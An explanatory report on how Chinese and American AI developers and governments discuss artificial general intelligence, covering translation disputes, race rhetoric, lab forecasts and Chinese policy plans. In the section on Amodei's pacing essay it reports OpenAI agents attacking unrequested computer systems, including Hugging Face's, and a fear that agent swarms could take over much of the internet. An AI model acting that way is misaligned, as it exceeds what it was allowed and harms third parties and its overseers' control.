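# How Chinese and American AI developers and governments talk about artificial general intelligence

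## What AGI means in English and in Chinese

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading American developers say they are trying to build it, and American politicians and executives often describe a race with China to build it first. Chinese companies train similar models, and the Chinese government has treated AI as a national priority since at least 2017, but its published policy is mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and offices.

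The question is hard to answer partly because the Chinese phrase often translated as "AGI" also has a more modest meaning, and officials who use it seldom say which they intend. The English terms are imprecise too, so this section starts with them.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, gave the common definition of AGI in The Wire China in September 2025 as the theoretical point at which AI systems match or outperform humans on most cognitive tasks. He noted that people usually add a strategic claim, that whoever gets there first gains a crucial advantage. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. One proposed route from AGI to ASI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then repeat the process. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) describes how important this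 loop is to American thinking. If it can start, and if it ends in an "intelligence explosion" that transforms armies and economies, then even a short lead might be decisive. Without the loop, coming second would probably matter less, as it did with electricity.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, defined the slang term "AGI-pilled" in early 2025 in a staged debate between a Believer, who holds that China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. An AGI-pilled person thinks that AI able to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains is possible, that it will probably arrive within years rather than decades, and that this prospect justifies large-scale investment. A scientist who has devoted her career to AGI but expects it in thirty years would not qualify. ChinaTalk considered OpenAI and Anthropic AGI-pilled, and judged that the Skeptic had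 the stronger case about China, especially about its government.

Several Chinese institutions and companies recur in this report. The Politburo, about two dozen senior figures from the Communist Party, the state and the army, sets the country's political direction. The State Council, the central government's executive branch, issued AI Plus in August 2025, a programme for spreading AI through nearly every industry and public service. DeepSeek, which the investment firm High-Flyer founded and funded, became famous abroad in early 2025 for its R1 model. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that also trains the Qwen models. Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), Moonshot and MiniMax are younger companies that build their own large models and compete with the established internet firms Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance.

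### The Chinese term and the quarrel over it

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", *rengong* means "artificial", and *zhineng* means "intelligence". *Rengong zhineng* is the everyday Chinese term for AI. The full term therefore reads as "general AI", whereas the English term puts "general" between "artificial" and "intelligence".

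*China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), by Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats that difference in word order as important. Psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe people, so the researchers argued that the English term suggests human traits such as emotion and consciousness, while the Chinese order does not. From hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that the Chinese phrase refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, equal it or exceed it. They also found a far less common Chinese version that copies the English order, 人工通用智能, and hoped it would not catch on.

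In a later interview with Kuo for *The Diplomat*, two of the same researchers, Hannas and Chang, instead emphasised that "both sides are talking the same endgame." They listed doubts about the Chinese term first among the "myths and misinformation" about China's pursuit of AGI. They had by then studied thousands of documents and found that Chinese writers used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. By their account, Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase for the same concept. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order and had kept "AGI" only because people might misread the abbreviation "GAI".

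The history weakens any argument from word order, since the order is largely due to an awkward acronym. But the finding about interchangeable use is less decisive than it sounds. It shows that Chinese writers treat the two terms as translations of each other, not what they mean by them. For example, someone who writes "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase in an article about chatbots is using the terms interchangeably, but means something modest by both.

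CSET has interpreted the term both ways. In January 2025, its *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* defined general AI as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills, and called it a key strategic goal of research in both countries. The same month, its translators chose "general purpose AI" for Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview with the AI scientist of that name. Their note explains that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI rather than one resembling human cognition. That may be right as a rule of thumb, but it fits Zhu badly, because he went on to ask for a system that can take on unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and decide according to its own values.

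The view that holds up best is that the English translation of the Chinese term depends on context. Heide took this view in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a 2023 post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and gave three translations in use, "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". He was writing about the Politburo's first use of the term in a meeting readout, that April. The state-run *Economic Daily* then defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Depending on how strictly it is read, that definition could cover a good chatbot or only something nobody had built.

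*People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, also ran an article explaining the term. ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes it as proof of the modest meaning, because it contrasts general AI with "specialised" AI that can do only set tasks. Chan reads it the same way. But the passage Chan reproduces contains both meanings within a few lines. It gives general AI the alternative name "strong AI", a term long used for machines that think as people do, and describes a system that draws inferences in a human-like way. Its example is more modest, a program that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task.

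Usage elsewhere in China is just as mixed. *基于ChatGPT的通用人工智能发展情况及对广东的启示* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of what ChatGPT meant for Guangdong province, applies the phrase to ChatGPT and similar systems. The editor's introduction to *通用AI元年已过,落地应用如何破局?*, a commentary by Li, Li and Zhang in the Chinese edition of *Global Times*, calls 2023 "year one" of general AI. These writers treat general AI as something that already exists and discuss how to use it. The University of Hong Kong's interpreting glossary, however, pairs the term directly with AGI in its entry *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧*, where 智慧 is a regional variant for "intelligence".

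Chinese writers who want to refer to the American concept can simply use the Latin letters "AGI". Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng put them in the Chinese headline of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which ran in the Chinese military's newspaper in January 2025. DeepSeek's founder also used "AGI" to name his company's goal. Chinese writers use English to clarify other terms too. DigiChina's *How China talks about ‘agentic AI’* found a state think tank adding the English word "agent" in brackets to specify which of several Chinese expressions it meant.

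Even the English abbreviation "AGI" does not always refer to the concept of artificial general intelligence in China. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examines "Way to AGI", a Chinese community site that had drawn more than two million visitors by 2025. The site holds hundreds of documents on building chatbots, choosing chips and making money from AI products, but only two articles, both by one author, deal with AGI as a concept. Qian concludes that "AGI" stands for Silicon Valley glamour and quick income among these hobbyists. She also mentions a new "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as being all about bubbles. She suggests that anyone asking how AGI-pilled China is should first specify what they mean by AGI and which people they mean by China.

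### One sentence translated twice

An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose a provincial government publishes this line:

我省将加快通用人工智能研发,到2030年在制造业和医疗领域广泛应用。

One translator writes: "Our province will accelerate research and development of artificial general intelligence and apply it widely in manufacturing and health care by 2030." Another writes the same sentence with "general-purpose AI" instead of "artificial general intelligence."

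In the first translation, a provincial government appears to be funding a machine with human-level abilities and expects to have it on factory floors within a few years, so the date implies a forecast that AGI will arrive soon. In the second, the date is an adoption target like those officials set for broadband or electric buses, and the research money probably goes to large language models and the data to train them. An analyst in Washington who saw only the first translation could reasonably report that a Chinese province believed AGI was near. The Chinese sentence alone neither supports nor rules out that claim. The analyst would have to check the rest of the document for a definition of the term, the projects being funded, and any mention of human-level performance.

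Translations of official documents show the same split. In 2023 Beijing's municipal government issued a set of measures with the phrase in the title. Chan translates it there as "General-Purpose AI" and finds that the measures, which support computing, data, models and applications, hardly differ from any other discussion of AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) translates the text as being about AGI and calls it the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Jamestown also points to a passage on brain-inspired and embodied research as new paths, but its argument still relies partly on its translation where it needs evidence. The dispute resumed in March 2026 over half a sentence in the new Five-Year Plan. In the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a commenter responded to the title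 by saying that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation.

### Believing, aiming and paying

Even if the translation were settled and everyone agreed that a speaker meant human-level AI, it would be easy to infer too much from the statement. Believing that AGI is near, naming it as a goal and spending as if it were near are separate things, and the term "AGI-pilled" conflates the first and the last. A founder can want AGI but think it is decades away, and an official can expect it soon but wish it weren't coming. A cloud company can build many data centres because customers want to rent them, whatever its managers think about AGI.

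The best evidence of belief in AGI is a dated forecast, preferably from someone with nothing to sell, or a decision that would be foolish if AGI were far away. Chan finds little of either in China. He writes that technology leaders there talk about AGI freely but don't give the very short timelines that some of their American counterparts do. Official statements convey no expectation that AGI will arrive soon. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that prominent Chinese figures must think AGI is possible, since they have voiced fears that it could threaten human existence. That is fair, but it doesn't show when they expect AGI to arrive.

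A goal is easier to document because people announce it, but they risk little by doing so. A founder who says "AGI" may be addressing investors, potential hires and officials at once. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports that Zhu, the scientist in the translated interview, told the state broadcaster CGTN in March 2026 that most company people who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the word to raise funds and attract attention. Zhu is hardly neutral, since he runs a state-backed institute for general AI and presents its virtual child, Tong Tong, as the first real AGI agent, but the incentive he describes is real. Geopolitechs adds that companies often have no shared internal definition, so a chief executive's remark may be only a personal view. Such a remark deserves more weight when the speaker risks something by making it, as when a founder tells investors that revenue will have to wait.

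Many offices contribute to a state plan, and officials learn from it what their superiors will reward. In the forum thread about the 2026 plan, one participant argued that Five-Year Plan priorities usually influence the promotion criteria for provincial leaders, and so commit resources in a way that the 2017 AI plan did not. The participant cited no source, but if the point is right, a phrase in a Five-Year Plan matters more than the same phrase in a minister's speech. The phrase is still weak evidence of what the government believes, because governments routinely list technologies they want explored without expecting them to arrive soon.

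Budgets are harder to fake than words, and they sometimes suggest less ambition. After the Politburo's 2023 meeting, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology used the ambiguous phrase to name a focus of a funding round. The ministry had grouped the subject with humanoid robots and the metaverse. ChinaTalk's Skeptic looked at the projects and found plans for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

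Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of belief in AGI. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the Believer argues that Chinese firms would build giant clusters if they could get the chips. The Skeptic answers that China was on course to add more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small, underused sites, which suggests a lack of conviction as well as of supply. High spending doesn't necessarily show belief in AGI either, since a $47 billion state fund for semiconductors makes sense on ordinary economic or military grounds.

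Chan proposes watching what Beijing does with chips, computing and models. He argues that a government racing to build AGI would import every Nvidia processor it could, combine the country's computing power into one system and stop its companies from giving their models away. As of February 2026, Beijing was doing none of these things. His indicators are good tests of whether Beijing thinks AGI is imminent, but poorer tests of whether it wants AGI at all, because a government that expected AGI in fifteen years might well protect its own chipmakers first.

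## How American labs and Washington talk about AGI

Chan found few dated forecasts of AGI in China. American labs publish them, and OpenAI has set itself a deadline. OpenAI originally gave no date, and its 2018 Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition sets an economic standard but doesn't specify who decides when a system has met it.

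By 2026 OpenAI was working towards a goal that was easier to test. *Research acceleration* (2026), its September account of its own laboratory, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its research staff were already getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for each day they worked themselves, though people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI added that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement.

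Anthropic tends to write "transformative AI", or "a country of geniuses in a data center", where others would write AGI. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible worlds in 2028 because the company expects transformative AI to have arrived by then. *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

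Two of Anthropic's experiments come closer to research. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 the best model's result was about a 3-fold speed-up, and by April 2026 it was about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the performance gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic says that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready for it.

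Both companies measured their own products, and both have investors to impress. Still, OpenAI could be embarrassed if it misses its March 2028 date. The labs' leaders also disagree about timing. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI with the abilities of a Nobel laureate within a few years, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade at 50 per cent.

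### How the race entered policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, from reporting in the *New Yorker*, that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He told them OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's State Council did publish a plan in 2017 for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

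Fear of falling behind China influenced American policy before the idea of AGI did. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Transformer, three further ideas then took hold among officials: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Anyone who accepts all three has a reason to slow China down despite almost any drawback.

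Two essays from 2024 spread that reasoning. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for political reform. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would recognise the importance of AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power stations to stay ahead of the CCP.

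In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. The comparison with the atomic bomb rests on the assumptions that the work will end in a finished product and that a rival might finish first. Critics of the idea of an AGI race dispute both.

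OpenAI made commercial use of the rivalry with China in 2025, when it sent the White House science office its suggestions for a national AI plan. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including those for faster data centre construction, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

The Trump administration kept describing AI as a race but mostly stopped talking about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI, which it proposes to win by getting as much of the world as possible to use American technology. David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, said that winning meant a world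 that "runs on the American technology stack". On this view, a country wins through diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. Here the American and Chinese governments sounded more like each other than like OpenAI.

Anthropic kept pressing the older view. In Senate testimony, Tarun Chhabra (2025), who had advised the Biden White House on technology before joining the company, complained that even Biden's team had not acted decisively or fast enough to extend America's lead. President Trump also wanted America to lead, but did not specify the goal. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) quotes his objection to calls for restraint that September: "whoever wins AI wins". Michael Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) mentions that by December AI executives had signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The labs' vocabulary was now in the title of an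 official document, even though Trump's own adviser had dismissed AGI.

### The case against the race story

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-author Kristy Loke attacked this way of talking in The Wire China in September 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh then worked on a longer paper with three others, one of whom drew on it for the Transformer article. They argue that a race needs at least two competitors. They accept that several American companies are racing, spending enormous sums to reach AGI before one another, but they doubt that China is racing too.

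They report that most of China's influential policy advisers regard current methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. They add that the leadership has not made AGI a national target, that it is unclear whether it wants AGI in the American sense, and that no one has found a Manhattan Project-style investment. Like Chan, Transformer points out that Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power. It adds that Chinese planners compare AI with steam engines and electricity.

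This evidence concerns what the Chinese government is doing now. It is good evidence, because a programme on the scale of the American build-out would be hard to hide, but it doesn't rule out a smaller AGI effort inside institutes and companies. Critics such as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are careful to claim only that China is not "presently" racing.

Their remaining premise is that the people who tell the story profit from it. Transformer gives several examples. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that a state bill on AI safety testing would let China take the lead. Scale AI and Palantir both warned about China while winning large Pentagon contracts. Samm Sacks of the think tank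 New America called it an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

But the story could be true even if companies profit from it. Their interests also conflict. Nvidia invokes American leadership to argue for selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic invokes it to argue that China should not get them. The critics' publisher, Transformer, has ties to one side too. It discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also financed two of the research centres behind Biden's strategy. The profit motive explains why the story spread so easily and is a reason to check it, but the case against the story has to rest on what China does.

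The critics' practical worry is that telling this story could make it true. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### What defenders of the race story reply

Prominent Chinese companies say they want AGI, which is the simplest reply to the claim that China is not racing to build it. Transformer concedes this about the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, but argues that they mean different things by the term and invest a fraction of what their American counterparts do. That argument is effective against the claim that China as a country is racing, but less effective against the claim that some Chinese companies are, since a company can compete with less money.

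In its reply, *2028*, Anthropic drops the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The company instead expects a continuing contest over four things: the most capable models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It ranks model capability first. China is the only other country with well-funded, highly talented labs pursuing frontier AI. On this view, it hardly matters whether Beijing believes in AGI, because any capable model those labs produce becomes available to a government that already uses AI for censorship, surveillance and hacking.

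This is a different argument from the one the critics attack, and most of their evidence doesn't refute it. But it weakens the original case for hurry. If there is no finish line, a lead of a few months gives only a few months of advantage, and anyone arguing for hurry has to show what a government could do in that time that would last. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds that Amodei's writing leaves out this step. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal edge in one kind of model would turn into military domination, and how China would react if America did obtain an overwhelming advantage.

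Defenders can also say that China's intentions could change quickly. Aschenbrenner predicted what China would do once it recognised the importance of AGI, so evidence that it had not done so in 2025 doesn't refute him. The Politburo could make AGI a priority at a single meeting, but it could not produce the chips that quickly. *2028* cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. If those figures are roughly right, a change of mind in Beijing would take years to produce a rival programme, unless China could buy or smuggle the hardware. The possibility of such a change is therefore a decent argument for export controls but a poor one for racing.

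### Amodei's essay and the limits of slowing down

In January 2026 Amodei said at Davos that the United States could not slow down because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. By September he thought it had to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

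Amodei proposed "pacing" rather than stopping. Labs would keep training models but spend more time making them safe, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

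He thinks competition with China limits how much time democracies can take. If American companies slow down by more than their lead over CCP-associated projects, he argues, those projects will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the means he favours: keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, guarding models against theft, and preventing unauthorised distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

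*2028* put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. In November, Amodei put the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his next essay. By his own rule, the democracies could then slow down for a year at most, the bottom of the range he hoped for. A longer slowdown would require a bigger lead or Chinese restraint, and by late 2026 Washington and Beijing had only agreed to talk. The democracies may be able to slow down for longer than the rule implies, though. Anthropic maintains that Chinese labs stay close partly by distilling American models. If so, slower American progress would give Chinese labs less to copy and slow them down too.

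Anthropic's steps so far are modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Freedom Bunker reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read the September essay as an offer to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but after the sequel he changed the 50 to 85. OpenAI's leaders also published an essay on 30 November. According to Parekh, they called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but named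 no waiting period and no one to enforce the limits.

### How large a lead would be enough?

On a trip to Washington, Zilan Qian kept hearing that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could slow down. She asked people how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In her December 2026 analysis for ChinaTalk, Qian argues that no lead will feel sufficient, because the anxiety about China doesn't come from measured capability. Evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones over the previous year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up or about to win.

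She traces this to other Chinese strengths that people cite whenever the benchmarks look reassuring. One is talent, but although a few prominent researchers have returned to China, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked in American institutions in 2019 were still in American institutions in 2025. Another is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for a lack of chips. People also credit China with vast data, but Chinese accounts for only about 1.1 per cent of web content. American labs now get much of their improvement from specialised training after the initial training on internet data, and China's suppliers for this later stage are still at an early stage of development.

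Qian thinks that in each case people mistake an ambition for an achievement, a resource for a capability, or a striking example for the whole picture. None of these strengths would let China overtake during a slowdown of the length Amodei has in mind. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI at all.

Anthropic is a partial exception to her complaint, since *2028* judged that stricter controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. But it presented that lead as an enormous advantage and never as the point at which America could relax, so the paper gives little help to an official deciding when to start slowing down. Qian's diagnosis is also limited, because benchmarks measure what models can do today and can't rule out the surprise that some people fear. Her answers on talent, power and data reduce that worry but don't remove it.

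### Doubters, and a business that sells products

Some prominent Americans in AI don't accept the labs' view of AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he also accuses Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers to win rules that would hurt open models and limit competition. David Sacks made a similar accusation from inside the administration, and Amodei rejects the accusation.

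When Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would pursue general intelligence, he told *The Verge* that he had no neat definition of it and wasn't sure that crossing any particular threshold would feel profound. In 2025 he put Meta's AI work under the name Superintelligence Labs.

The American labs are also growing businesses. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that when Amodei called for frontier AI development to slow, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI commercially, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. It reportedly planned to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. Karpf takes this as a reason not to let Amodei set the pace. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of the waiting period and the delayed training.

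Product revenue and the pursuit of AGI support each other at these companies. *2028* counts revenue among America's main advantages over China because it pays for the computing power needed to build better models. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to programmers and also uses it to write most of the code for the next Claude. Nobody takes those sales as a sign that Anthropic has lost interest in transformative AI, so a Chinese company's attention to paying customers doesn't by itself show that it lacks interest in AGI.

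## China's national plans from 2017 to 2026

A focus on applications is not enough to determine what the Chinese government thinks about AGI. Six central documents and speeches set the direction of its AI policy between 2017 and 2026. Three of them contain the term 通用人工智能 (AGI), each in a single clause.

Analysts disagree about how important AGI is in this record. Matthew Johnson, who wrote the October 2025 paper for the Jamestown Foundation, thinks AGI steadily became a top-priority project of the Communist Party. Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic see a programme for spreading a useful technology, with AGI as a minor part.

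### One clause in the 2017 plan

The State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, the year after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at Go. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The target size of the core AI industry rose from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. The plan included no test of how capable AI should be at any stage. The closest it came to one was the hope that AI with "autonomous learning ability" would achieve breakthroughs in many areas by 2025.

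The 2017 plan mentions general AI (通用人工智能) once, in a list of research topics, where it calls for "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of general AI. Chan calls this a passing mention, while Johnson treats it as the start of a theme that continues through all later policy. Later in the same paper, Johnson writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term, although he has already quoted it from the 2017 plan.

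The preference for applications is just as old. Under a heading about markets, the State Council told planners to "remain oriented toward application" and to commercialise results quickly. Under another, about leading in technology, it asked for "transformational and disruptive breakthroughs" in theory and methods. So Beijing was asking for both basic research and quick commercial use five years before ChatGPT and the broad American chip controls.

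Spending on the resulting AI "megaproject" was modest. ChinaTalk puts it at about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. The government's priorities at the time included facial recognition, surveillance and self-driving cars.

In October 2018 Xi Jinping held a Politburo study session on AI and urged scientists to venture into its "uncharted zones". He did not use the term AGI, but Johnson argues that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions" because Xi wanted China to lead in theory and control key technologies. This inference is weak because leaders ask for bold basic research in many fields. If such a request counts as evidence of AGI ambitions even when nobody mentions AGI, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against them.

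### The Politburo's sentence in 2023

China's top leadership took up the phrase in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. At its quarterly meeting on the economy, the Politburo concluded, in Heide's translation, that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". The rest of the sentence called for an innovation ecosystem and for attention to risk. It gave no definition, budget or date. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the term as AGI and described it as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies", which is vaguer than most American definitions.

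Chinese party newspapers usually follow a major announcement with articles that clarify it, according to ChinaTalk. The *People's Daily* published one on general AI, with a headline that repeated the Politburo's words. The article mixed the modest meaning of the term with the ambitious one. ChinaTalk adds that the article described general AI as being in its "early stages". Whichever meaning the writer had in mind, someone who expected the technology to transform the world within a few years wouldn't describe it that way.

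Ministries and cities then had to turn the Politburo's sentence into projects. In its funding round, the industry ministry listed general AI alongside the metaverse and described data centres with only 1,024 processors. This suggests that its officials thought the Politburo was naming one more emerging technology to support.

Beijing's city government went further in two documents from 2023, which, as Heide describes them, dealt largely with shortages. Officials called the need for computing power "urgent" and planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center to give developers of large models subsidised access. They also planned to use computing power in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. A second partnership, with nine initial members, would increase the supply of training data. The city wanted research on reasoning, AI agents and alternative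 ways of building general AI. It was also interested in "intent alignment", which means getting models to do what people want, and planned security assessments for models that could influence public opinion on a large scale.

Heide saw a clear shift towards the kind of AI that DeepMind and OpenAI were pursuing. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points to the uses named in the details of such local policies, including health care, government services, urban management and self-driving cars. Both descriptions are accurate. In 2023 a city that wanted better medical chatbots and a city that wanted human-level AI would have bought much the same chips and data for training large language models. The research on alternative routes is harder to explain as an effort to build better chatbots, and it is the best local evidence for Johnson's reading.

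Among other local programmes, Anhui province had a three-year action plan for general AI and co-hosted a national competition in the city of Wuhu with more than 300 project teams. Inner Mongolia held a competition that drew over 120 companies. Both events had "Innovation Application Competition" in their titles, so the organisers presumably thought companies could already apply general AI. In April 2025 Shanghai invited work on what the Jamestown Foundation translates as "New Generation AGI", and named five branches: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Shanghai's invitation reads more like a broad research agenda.

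*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes ChinaTalk's comparison of the 2023 and 2024 meetings of the National People's Congress, China's national legislature. In 2023, some delegates cheered for an AGI "moonshot", but a year later most saw AGI as a distant goal, detached from China's economic reality. The government's work report for 2024 included the AI Plus initiative instead. The 2025 report repeated the initiative and added a promise of "AI-enabled phones and computers".

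### Xi's instruction in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor from Xi'an, gave the lecture, and Xi Jinping then spoke. In CSET's translation of the official account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi tells officials to "be strongly oriented toward applications". Xinhua's own English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), has "prioritize application-oriented development". The Chinese phrase, 突出应用导向, appears in the headline of the official account. The account does not mention AGI.

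Rinehart took the session as evidence that China was choosing adoption over AGI. Johnson replied that Xi gave equal weight to breakthroughs and deployment, and Xi did ask for both. He said that winning superiority in AI would require breakthroughs in "basic theory, methods, and tools", and he wanted the country to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software. In the Chinese account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, he also acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory and core technology.

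Johnson then overstates his case by calling the speech a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as attainable. He notes that Xi spoke of "new generation" AI, and that the State Council's 2017 account of new-generation AI included the clause on general AI. But officials have used "new generation" as a stock phrase for years, so by this reasoning nearly every Chinese official who has given a speech on AI since 2017 has tacitly endorsed AGI.

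### AI Plus and its targets

The State Council issued AI Plus four months later. Its opening paragraph calls for AI to reshape how people work and live, bring about a "revolutionary leap" in productivity, and change the "relations of production", a Marxist term for how a society owns and organises its economy. Chan compares the programme with Internet Plus, a 2015 initiative that similarly promoted the internet across industry and public services.

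The numerical targets in the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) are narrower than the opening suggests. By 2027, the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" should exceed 70 per cent (a close translation of 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超70%). By 2030, it should exceed 90 per cent.

The State Council also set broader goals for the same dates, without numerical targets. By 2027 AI should be deeply integrated with six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and international cooperation. By 2030 the "intelligent economy" should be an important source of growth, and by 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

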